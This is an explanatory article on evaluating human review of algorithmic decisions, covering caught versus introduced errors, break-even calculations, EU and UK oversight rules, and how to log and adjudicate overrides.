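# Human Review of Algorithmic Decisions: Counting the Errors It Corrects and the Errors It Introduces

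## What human review can do to an algorithm's output

In human review of an algorithmic decision, a person accepts or changes a computer program's output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, before it takes effect. The program may be a model trained on past cases or a plain set of rules. For example, judges review scores for a defendant's risk of a new arrest, and doctors review suspicious spots that software has marked on a scan. Many governments have written human review into law, usually under the name of human oversight, because they expect the reviewer to stop the program's mistakes. Reviewers sometimes do, but they can also change correct answers, so any evaluation of human review has to count both.

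In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse see a score from a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and the staff decide which families to investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the wrong scores.

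In Detroit, human review let an algorithm's error stand. The police department's facial recognition software matched a man to a crime he had not committed, and officers arrested him based only on that match, although it was clearly incorrect. Green describes this as the first known arrest in the United States due to faulty facial recognition.

The two outcomes in which the algorithm was right leave less evidence, so an invented case shows them more clearly. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in an online psychology magazine, imagines a hospital where doctors check treatment plans drawn up by a program called DocBot. Suppose DocBot proposes the right antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia, and the doctor lets the correct output stand by signing the plan. DocBot is right again about the patient in the next bed, but the doctor remembers someone who reacted badly to the drug last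 month and overturns the correct output by switching to a weaker drug, and the patient gets worse. American judges in several jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some of those recommendations were surely correct. But the records show only that detention went up, and cannot show which of the detained defendants would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble.

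### The terms

An override is any change a reviewer makes to the algorithm's output, whether right or wrong. A caught error is a wrong output that the reviewer changes to a right one. A missed error is a wrong output that is still wrong after review. An introduced error is a right output that the reviewer changes to a wrong one.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's output was wrong | Caught error | Missed error |
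| Algorithm's output was correct | Correct output left standing | Introduced error |

Missed errors include cases where the reviewer notices a problem but replaces the output with another wrong answer. This can happen when the output is a diagnosis, but not when it is a yes or no.

All these counts are relative to the algorithm-alone baseline, which is what would have happened if every output had taken effect without review. Caught and introduced errors are departures from that baseline. A missed error still harms the person affected, as it did the man in Detroit, but the reviewer has not changed the outcome because the mistake would have gone through anyway.

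The catch rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Override precision is the share of all overrides that turn a wrong output into a right one. The net effect is errors corrected minus errors introduced, as a count or as a share of all cases reviewed.

Errors also differ in how much damage they do. A harm weight is a number for how bad one kind of error is compared with another, such as jailing someone who would have caused no trouble compared with releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. The break-even point is the value of a rate or weight at which review does exactly as much good as harm. All of this depends on first settling which answer was right. Adjudication is a later, independent judgement of that question by a person who does not know who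 gave which answer.

### Why anyone expects review to help

A human reviewer may have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. An algorithm works from the inputs its designers chose and the patterns in the data they had, and some relevant facts are in neither. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a program that decides welfare claims and an applicant whose hardship is not documented. A caseworker can learn about the hardship by talking to the applicant. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the program may not detect that it can't handle a case and refer it to a person.

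Officials also have a reason for human review besides accuracy. Judges, social workers and police officers have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these demands conflict. Algorithms are meant to make decisions more consistent. According to Green, governments add a reviewer so that decisions can still take individual circumstances into account.

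Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the classic illustration. An equation based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If you then learned that he had just broken his leg, it would not be sensible to stick with the equation. Writers on the subject have called such facts "broken legs" ever since.

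The broken-leg example is convincing because the injury is certain, almost settles the outcome, and is rare enough that the equation's author had no reason to include it. Most facts that prompt an override are weaker. For example, a judge may think a defendant seems sullen in court. The judge may be misreading him, sullenness may have little to do with whether he returns for trial, and if it does matter, the score may already reflect it indirectly through his record. Even so, the sullenness can feel to the judge as much like special knowledge as a broken leg would.

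Meehl himself came to share this worry. He, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the research in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. The clinicians wrongly changed more predictions than they rightly changed, so the net effect was negative. The three researchers suggested that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might do better than it, but nobody had yet studied that properly.

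### Why the same freedom can do harm

A reviewer who can override an algorithm does not necessarily know when to do so. In the hospital story, DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and human doctors get 80%, and In-Mind asks how often doctors with that record could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. DocBot makes nine right diagnoses for each wrong one, so the doctors have nine times as many opportunities to introduce an error as to correct one. They can still improve on DocBot despite being less accurate overall, but only if they step in mainly where they know something it lacks, which is the broken-leg condition.

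Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well. Green also argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. Reviewers who are free to override an algorithm can also act on their own prejudices. Green cites studies in which American judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

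Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of deferring too readily to the system, which psychologists call automation bias. It takes two forms. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Police officers in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Deference leaves the system's errors uncorrected, while reviewers' misplaced confidence in their own judgment introduces new ones. The same reviewer can do both, so how often a reviewer overrides the system does not reliably show how vigilant they are.

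### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, asked whether governments were justified in relying on human review as they do. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, following the model of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Fourteen stress that an official must keep discretion over the decision. Seven go further and require "meaningful" human input, which in practice means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves.

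Green finds the same "uninterrogated assumption" behind all three demands, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that an agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion already exists in most high-stakes settings, and people tend to use it to override algorithms in harmful ways. Explanations meant to make human input "meaningful" can lead people to trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

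His second criticism is that the policies themselves cause harm. If everyone believes that a person will catch the mistakes, an agency can feel justified in adopting a poor algorithm, and the person using it gets the blame when something goes wrong. Detroit's police chief blamed the wrongful arrest on the investigation rather than on facial recognition, though by his own admission the system was wrong 96% of the time.

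Green's claim that people "typically" override algorithms for the worse rests on a mixture of laboratory experiments and court records. As noted earlier, the court records show a rise in detention but not which detentions were wrong. The evidence from Allegheny County points the other way, as Green acknowledges. He also treats the best that review could achieve as an open empirical question, and mentions designs that might raise it, such as having reviewers commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. His narrower claim, that policymakers rarely cite evidence that review works, is much harder to dispute. It is enough to support his main proposal, which is that an agency that wants to rely on human oversight should first have to show, with experiments, that people can do the overseeing and that outcomes improve. None of the policies he examined required such a test.

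He also argues that some uses of algorithms are unjust even when accurate, and that good review would only make them look more respectable. Counting errors cannot settle that question, or whether people have a right to a human decision for reasons of dignity or due process. In-Mind makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, arguing that lawmakers treated review almost entirely as a way to reduce risk and neglected its other uses, such as giving people someone they can argue with.

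### What the law and regulators ask for

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category it defines by product type and by use. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. They should also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

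A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That might have spared the man in Detroit, but EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* now sets two start dates. Uses that the Act lists as high-risk must comply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. AI inside products that other EU laws regulate must comply from 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late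 technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. A system already on the market before its start date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office could therefore keep using an unchanged older tool until then without meeting Article 14.

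Article 14 does not require anyone to count the errors that human reviewers catch or the errors they introduce. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks that may emerge when the system is in use, which could be read generously to include harmful overrides. But the only weakness in reviewers that it names is over-reliance, which leads to missed errors, and it does not mention the opposite weakness of overturning good outputs. (Other articles of the Act deal with risk management and with monitoring after sale.) Even the duty concerning over-reliance may be hard to enforce, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), which also objects that the Act relies on the companies that supply AI systems and does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias.

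The EDPS paper of September 2025 comes closer. It gives practical guidance and does not interpret the law. It defines oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and as "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Taken literally, these definitions require a positive net effect, which nobody could show without counting the errors that review introduces. The paper also rejects the assumption that people and machines together do better than either alone.

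When the EDPS turns to practical measures, though, it leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Nearly all its examples concern people who failed to step in. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited employment advisers from overriding a program that sorted job seekers into categories of support. In Australia, staff passed on automated welfare debt notices without proper review because management wanted a high volume. The exception is an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. In its conclusion, the EDPS calls for standard metrics to show whether human involvement "effectively detects, mitigates, and corrects errors or harmful outcomes", but it does not ask for a metric of correct outputs that people overturned.

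The omission matters in practice because regulators watch for agreement with the algorithm as a sign of trouble. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, and questions on that basis whether officers were exercising their own judgement. Perhaps they were not, but careful officers would also agree with the program 95% of the time if it were right 95% of the time, so the figure alone doesn't show which was the case. Some European guidance that Green surveyed warns agencies that if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, regulators may treat the decisions as solely automated. That warning gives agencies a reason to want more overrides, whether or not the overrides are correct.

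Researchers have started to ask whether human review introduces errors as well as whether it corrects them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. They rank what oversight can achieve in three levels, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and intervening on wrong outputs while leaving good ones alone. At the third level, oversight also reduces the risks that human intervention creates. The EDPS's proposed metrics would reach the second level, since an agency could satisfy them with a list of caught errors.

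## Why a count of caught errors does not show the benefit of review

An agency that published only the number of errors its reviewers caught, as the EDPS's proposed metrics would allow, could report accurate figures even if review made its decisions worse overall. A hypothetical benefits office illustrates how this can happen.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a year. An algorithm answers each one yes or no and gets 5% of them wrong, and a member of staff then reviews every answer. The reviewers correct 40% of the wrong answers and overturn 3% of the right ones. The algorithm gave 500 wrong answers, so the reviewers correct 200 errors. It gave 9,500 right answers, so they introduce 285. Review therefore raises the number of claimants with a wrong answer from 500 to 585, because the 3% applies to a much larger group than the 40%. The office could truthfully report that human review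 caught 200 errors, but that count leaves out the 285 that review introduced.

### The net effect per case

Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate and f their false-override rate. Of all the cases reviewed, a share e × c goes from wrong to right, and a share (1 − e) × f goes from right to wrong. The difference is the net effect:

net effect per case = (e × c) − ((1 − e) × f)

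For the benefits office, this is 0.0200 − 0.0285 = −0.0085, or 85 extra errors per 10,000 claims. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Harm weights can correct for that.

Correct outputs usually outnumber wrong ones, as they did in the DocBot example, and this can determine which way of working is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI across ten datasets. In the first, people see the AI's advice and then decide. In the second, a person and the AI answer independently, and another person settles any disagreement. The second method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the first when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. If those averages held, the second method would be more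 accurate with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time.

### Two break-even points

Review does exactly as much good as harm when e × c equals (1 − e) × f. Solving for f gives the highest false-override rate the office can tolerate:

break-even false-override rate = (e × c) ÷ (1 − e)

Reviewers who catch 200 of the algorithm's 500 errors do net harm if they overturn more than 200 of its 9,500 correct answers, or about 2.1%. Even reviewers who caught all 500 errors would do net harm if they overturned more than 5.3% of the correct answers.

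Solving for e instead gives the algorithm error rate at which review breaks even:

break-even algorithm error rate = f ÷ (c + f)

For these reviewers, the break-even error rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%. If the algorithm is wrong less often than that, their review adds more errors than it corrects. The break-even rate depends only on the reviewers, so an office that has measured its staff on test cases can compare their rate with the error rate of any algorithm it is thinking of buying.

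The same comparison works for part of a caseload. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system rated the factual accuracy of a set of examples and got 87.7% right, more than human raters did. But on the examples where the AI was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, while people got 71.3%. Having people rate just those examples raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was possible because the AI was wrong on nearly 40% of these examples, so a much larger share of its ratings needed correcting. The same reasoning applies to review, although people in this study gave their own ratings and did not review the AI's.

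### What happens when the algorithm improves

Suppose the benefits office changes its algorithm and keeps the same reviewers, who still catch 40% of errors and overturn 3% of correct answers.

| Algorithm error rate | Errors without review | Caught | Introduced | Net effect | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | +130 | 870 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | −85 | 585 |
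| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | −214 | 414 |

With the worst of these algorithms, review reduces the number of errors by 130. With the best, it more than doubles the number, from 200 to 414. As the algorithm improves, the reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct answers that they might wrongly change. The office still makes the fewest errors with the best algorithm, so it should keep that algorithm and change the review.

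This calculation holds both reviewer rates fixed, but in practice they would change. A better algorithm may leave errors that are harder to spot, which lowers the catch rate, and reviewers who learn that the system is seldom wrong may override it less, which lowers both rates. Research on people working with AI does show a similar pattern. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people to an AI system reduced performance where the AI outperformed the people and improved it where the AI did not.

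Rules on oversight do not adjust for the algorithm's error rate. UK data protection law sets extra conditions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and in March 2026 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on what counts as meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* lists criteria much like those in the "meaningful" policies that Green examined. It rules out relying on spot checks because some decisions would go unchecked. None of the criteria concerns whether the reviewer's changes are right. An office whose algorithm is wrong on 2% of claims could meet all of them even if its review doubled the number of errors.

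### How the usual measures can mislead

The number of caught errors grows with the caseload. An office ten times the size would report 2,000 caught errors while introducing 2,850. The number also grows when reviewers override more decisions. If managers urged staff to be more vigilant, and this raised the catch rate to 60% and the false-override rate to 6%, the office would catch 300 errors instead of 200 but introduce 570 instead of 285. The net effect would fall from −85 to −270.

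The catch rate removes the effect of caseload but still ignores the correct outputs. Staff who reversed every answer would have a catch rate of 100%, but would turn 9,500 correct answers into wrong ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case, an experiment in which 801 people without special training compared pairs of photographs. Some pairs showed two different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm would have wrongly matched, and others showed the same person twice. At the strictest security setting tested, the reviewers rejected about 80% of the false matches, which the researchers took as support for human review. The same reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches.

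With those rates, the formula gives a break-even error rate of about 29%. If 1,000 matches came in for review and 100 of them were false, reviewers like these would reject about 80 false matches and about 300 true ones. Real reviewers would probably do better. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs of both kinds, counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, and warn that showing each person nine false matches and only three true ones may have encouraged people to answer "different". Wrongly rejecting a match may also do much less harm than wrongly accepting one. A reader who saw only the 80% would have no reason to ask about the rejected true matches, the study's design, or the relative harm of the two errors.

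The catch rate alone can also mislead, because it can fall while decisions get better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. Raters corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI models write and test, recommends planting faults and recording how many the reviewers find. This measures the catch rate well, because the tester knows where the faults are, but it does not measure the false-override rate. To measure that, the tester would also have to include outputs already known to be correct and count how many the reviewers change.

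Regulators, including the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treat routine agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* describes analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs as a key part of monitoring. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it.

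The benefits office would do very well on that comparison. Its reviewers override 485 answers, or 4.85%, and the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time. The rates nearly match because the reviewers miss 300 errors, which lowers the override rate, and introduce 285, which raises it. Both kinds of mistake remain in the final decisions, which contain 585 errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for people who check AI answers: the accuracy they measure exceeds the true accuracy by the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, minus the share that are right and rejected. If the office treated its reviewers' verdicts as the truth, it would estimate the algorithm's accuracy at 95.15%, close to the actual 95%, even though the reviewers added errors overall. A reviewer who never overrode anything would look negligent by this measure but would leave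 the office with 85 fewer errors.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. These reviews help only if they establish which corrections were right.

Override precision is the best of the four measures, because it at least depends on whether the overrides were right. At the benefits office, 200 of 485 overrides were right, or 41%. Random reversals would be right 5% of the time, so the reviewers clearly have some skill, but most of their overrides are still wrong. For yes-or-no decisions with equally serious errors, review helps only if override precision is above 50%.

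When there are more than two possible answers, changing a wrong answer may not correct it. Suppose doctors change 100 of an algorithm's diagnoses, of which 55 were wrong and 45 were right, and replace 15 of the wrong ones with another wrong diagnosis. A hospital could report that most overrides concerned real mistakes, but the doctors would have corrected 40 errors and introduced 45.

Accuracy after review can also mislead unless it is compared with the accuracy of the algorithm alone. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw an accurate model's predictions were right 76% of the time, significantly better than chance, but the model alone was right about 90% of the time.

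### Planning models that leave out introduced errors

Some calculations that organisations could use to plan human review also leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. One common plan is to let the algorithm decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out where to draw the lines. Their algorithm gives each case a probability, p, that the right answer is yes. Low scores get an automatic no, high scores get an automatic yes, and cases in between go to a reviewer whom the researchers assume to be perfect. The benefit of reviewing a case is then the chance that the algorithm would have got it wrong, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This benefit is close to zero for clear cases but never negative, so in this model extra review can waste money but cannot do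 damage.

The benefits office's reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Among 100 cases with a score of 0.97, a perfect reviewer would correct the three that the algorithm got wrong. The office's reviewers would correct 1.2 of them on average and wrongly change 2.9 correct decisions. If their rates of correcting and introducing errors did not vary with the score, review would reduce errors only for scores between 0.07 and 0.93 and would add errors in clearer cases.

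Muric and Minton say they assumed that reviewers make no errors because such errors would have obscured the effects they wanted to study. They call the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward and leave it to future work. The assumption is reasonable in a mathematical study, but their practical results depend on it. They estimate that their own system for matching records could score above 0.985 on F1, a measure of accuracy on the yes cases where 1 is perfect, while sending fewer than 3% of pairs to people. They had no independent record of which matches were correct, so the estimate relies on the algorithm's probabilities being accurate and on people getting all of those pairs right.

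A simulation of the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, makes a similar assumption less explicitly. From October 2027, states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates having experienced staff check cases before payment. A caseworker makes the first decision, and software only helps reviewers choose what to check, but reviewers can still correct or introduce errors.

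In the simulation, a reviewer's general check of one part of a case, such as earned income, corrects the errors there half the time, and a check prompted by a specific warning from an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. When a check fails, the payment stays as it was. One warning in five is false, but a false warning only takes the reviewer five minutes to dismiss. A reviewer can never turn a correct payment into a wrong one. Chohlas-Wood varies nine assumptions to see whether the results hold, including how often reviewers succeed, but does not vary the assumption that reviewers introduce no errors.

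Leaving out introduced errors probably matters little for the AI warnings. Of 100 warnings, 80 would be real, and reviewers would correct 64 of those errors. Even if they acted on all 20 false warnings, they would correct more errors than they introduced. General checks are more vulnerable because most of them may find nothing to correct. If one check in 20 had an error to find, 100 checks would correct 2.5 errors, and reviewers who wrongly changed more than 2.6% of the correct payments would introduce more errors than they corrected. Chohlas-Wood's main finding is that risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as risk scores combined with AI warnings. Allowing for introduced errors would probably strengthen that finding, provided AI warnings are as reliable as he assumes, which he says nobody has yet shown. It would weaken the forecast that combined review could bring 26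 of the 27 states and other jurisdictions at or above 6% under that threshold, because combined review also uses general checks.

Even a rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes can give the wrong answer if the user counts only one kind. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a rule for software that reads figures from documents. A person should check a figure if the probability that the software read it correctly is below 1 − r − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error), where r is the probability that the figure is still wrong after review. Suppose the benefits office uses this rule and review costs nothing. If the office counts only the errors its reviewers missed, r is 3%, so the rule favours review for any algorithm less than 97% accurate, including the office's, which is 95% accurate. If it also counts the errors they introduced, r is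 5.85% and the threshold falls to 94.15%, so the rule favours leaving the algorithm's answers alone. The paper notes that the model may need to account for errors introduced during review.

### The figures to report

Four numbers are enough to report the effect of review: how many cases people reviewed, and how many errors they caught, introduced and missed. At the benefits office, reviewers checked 10,000 cases, caught 200 errors, introduced 285 and missed 300. Review did harm, because it introduced 85 more errors than it corrected. From all four numbers, a reader can also work out the algorithm's error rate, the rates at which reviewers caught and introduced errors, and both break-even points.

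Some studies already report both errors corrected and errors introduced. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) examines an AI system that revises its diagnoses as it gathers evidence. With clear images and its usual method of choosing evidence, the system corrected 45.9% of its wrong first answers (the correction rate) and changed 11.8% of its right ones to wrong ones (the harm rate). By the break-even formula, revising would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 20% of the first answers were wrong.

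Caught and introduced errors are easier to count than missed ones because both involve an override. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for audits, tells organisations to log every override and the reasons for it, and warns that reviewers may introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise". The benefits office would have 485 entries in its log, and an independent person would have to judge whether the algorithm or the reviewer was right in each. Missed errors are among the 9,515 answers that nobody changed. The office could check a random sample of those, but the result would be an estimate with a margin of error.

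## Recording both answers and deciding which one was right

To count caught, introduced and missed errors, an organisation has to store the algorithm's answer and the final answer for every case, not just those where a reviewer overrode the algorithm, and then find out which answers were right.

### What to store, and when

The organisation should save the algorithm's output before the reviewer opens the case. If the software has only one field for the decision, the reviewer's answer replaces the algorithm's, and nobody can later tell what would have happened without review. Running the algorithm again may not reproduce its original answer, because the supplier may have updated the algorithm or the file may contain new documents.

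*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for hospitals. The software opens a record when the model runs, stores the model's version, its inputs and the patient's identifier, and then adds the output. Outcomes and user feedback can be added much later under the same identifier. In a trial at an intensive care unit in Bern, clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. MedLog has no separate field for a reviewer's change, so an office that adapted it would have to add one.

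The benefits office could store the following for each claim:

| Field | When to store it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and algorithm version | When the algorithm runs | Claim 4417, version 3.2 |
| Algorithm's output | When the algorithm runs | Refuse |
| Reviewer | When the reviewer opens the claim | Reviewer 12 |
| Final decision | When the reviewer decides | Grant |
| Direction of change | When the reviewer decides | From refuse to grant |
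| Reason | When the reviewer decides | Applicant phoned to say she had lost her job |
| Right answer | After adjudication | Grant |

The direction of an override matters because wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one do different amounts of harm. Recording the reviewer's reason lets the office check later which kinds of reasons tend to accompany good overrides.

Some algorithms produce a score rather than a decision. To have a baseline for the algorithm alone, the office then needs a written rule, fixed in advance, for what decision each score would lead to without human review.

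### Comparing with the algorithm or with the unaided person

Suppose staff at the benefits office got 800 of every 10,000 claims wrong before it bought the algorithm. With the algorithm and human review together, the office gets 585 wrong, but the algorithm alone would have got only 500 wrong. Comparing the 585 errors with the staff's 800 shows whether the office was right to bring in the algorithm, and comparing them with the algorithm's 500 shows whether it is right to have people review the answers. An office that makes only the first comparison may credit its reviewers with an improvement that came from the algorithm.

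The office can measure both baselines on the same claims by storing the algorithm's answers while staff decide without seeing them. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend this kind of silent run for checking a system's accuracy locally, but note that it cannot show what happens once people act on the output.

A randomised trial can show how staff decide without the algorithm by giving them its answer in some cases and hiding it in others. The software should still store the hidden answers. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, warn that people's decisions change as they use an algorithm. A doctor who has relied on one for months may decide differently without it than a doctor who never had it, so switching it off for some of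 her patients may not restore her old performance. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, others never do, and a third group starts or stops using it at staggered times.

### Why a reviewer's change does not prove an error

The easiest way to decide which answer was right is to assume that the reviewer's was. Every override then counts as a caught error, and none counts as an introduced error, even when the reviewer was wrong. The benefits office would report 485 errors caught and none introduced.

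Two reviewers can also change different answers. In *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, a review of medical literature, two people independently checked the same 5,719 decisions that researchers had made with AI help about which articles to keep. One person changed four decisions and the other changed nine, with no overlap. If all 13 changes were right, each reviewer missed every error the other found, and both probably missed others. But some of the changes may have introduced errors, and the counts alone can't show whether any did.

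In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) had a physician settle disagreements between hospital staff and a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. US hospitals report whether they treated patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to a set of rules that takes 63 steps to apply. Staff called abstractors determine the answer from each patient's records. The researchers took 100 cases that the University of California San Diego's health system had already reported and had the model decide whether each one passed, failed, or fell outside the measure.

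The model's answer matched the reported answer in 90 cases. In the other ten, the physician judged the model more accurate in four and the abstractor more accurate in six. Abstractors missed a blood test that showed organ failure and twice overlooked clear notes of a suspected infection. The model mistook palliative radiotherapy for a decision to give comfort care only, and in three cases the system lacked some of the data it needed.

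Treating the human answers as the truth would have put the model's accuracy at 90% and the abstractors' at 100%. After the physician's review, the figures were 94% and 96%, assuming that the model and the abstractors were right whenever they agreed.

Poursoltan and colleagues, who include Boussina, later wrote that human error explained "nearly half" of the discrepancies. It explained four out of ten, and with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The abstractors never saw the model's answers, so none of the ten discrepancies was an override. The study therefore shows that disagreement with a person is weak evidence of an AI error, but it does not measure how often reviewers overturn correct answers.

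The physician's judgements are uncertain too, and another physician might have divided the ten cases differently. Boussina and colleagues do not describe blinding, and they cite earlier research in which three reviewers often disagreed about whether cases passed the same sepsis measure. Those reviewers' kappa was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

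People were right much more often in a literature search by the European Food Safety Authority. According to *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026), an AI system and a human reader disagreed on 34 of 597 records, and another reviewer sided with the human on 30 of them. The share of disagreements in which the person is wrong varies from task to task, so an organisation has to measure it for its own tasks.

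### Adjudicating without knowing who gave which answer

The adjudicator should be someone other than the reviewer. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two people made 1,700 judgements about patients' notes and disagreed on 165. The senior of the two, a neurologist, settled the disagreements, keeping their own answer in 93 cases and adopting the other person's in 72. The neurologist's greater expertise might explain the difference, but so might attachment to their earlier answers.

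The adjudicator should also not know which answer came from the algorithm. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists graded 50 answers without knowing which AI model had written each one or what grade an automated judge had given it. Neither saw the other's grades until both had finished. For reviewed decisions, the simplest method is to show the adjudicator only the evidence and ask for a fresh decision. An adjudicator who sees two different answers knows that a reviewer overrode the algorithm, and the reviewer's notes may reveal which answer came from the algorithm.

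Seeing the system's answer first can bias the adjudicator towards it. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026), a later trial of the San Diego sepsis system, reports 92% agreement between the system and expert reviewers. The experts checked the system's answers, and their decision was final. Agreement might have been lower if they had answered without seeing the system's answers first, and nobody independently judged who was right in the other 8%.

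Adjudicators need all the evidence that the reviewer had. If a reviewer granted a claim because the applicant phoned to say that she had lost her job, an adjudicator who sees only the original file will record a good override as an introduced error. The office must also decide beforehand whether the right answer is the best one on the evidence available at the time or the one that later events supported. Later evidence is often more reliable but is available only for some cases. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used CT scans to check 11 cases in which AI had flagged a fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. This was possible only for patients who had had a CT scan, and they may not be typical. Similarly, judges see whether a defendant returns for trial only if they release him.

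### Checking the answers that nobody changed

When a reviewer accepts the algorithm's answer, the final answer is the same, so accepted cases don't change the net effect of review. If the benefits office adjudicated only its 485 overrides, it would still correctly find that review added 85 errors. But it might also assume that the other 9,515 answers were right. It would then put the algorithm's error rate at 2% instead of 5%, and its reviewers' catch rate at 100% instead of 40%. From those figures it would calculate that the same reviewers would reduce errors with any algorithm that is wrong more than about 2.8% of the time, when the true threshold is about 7%.

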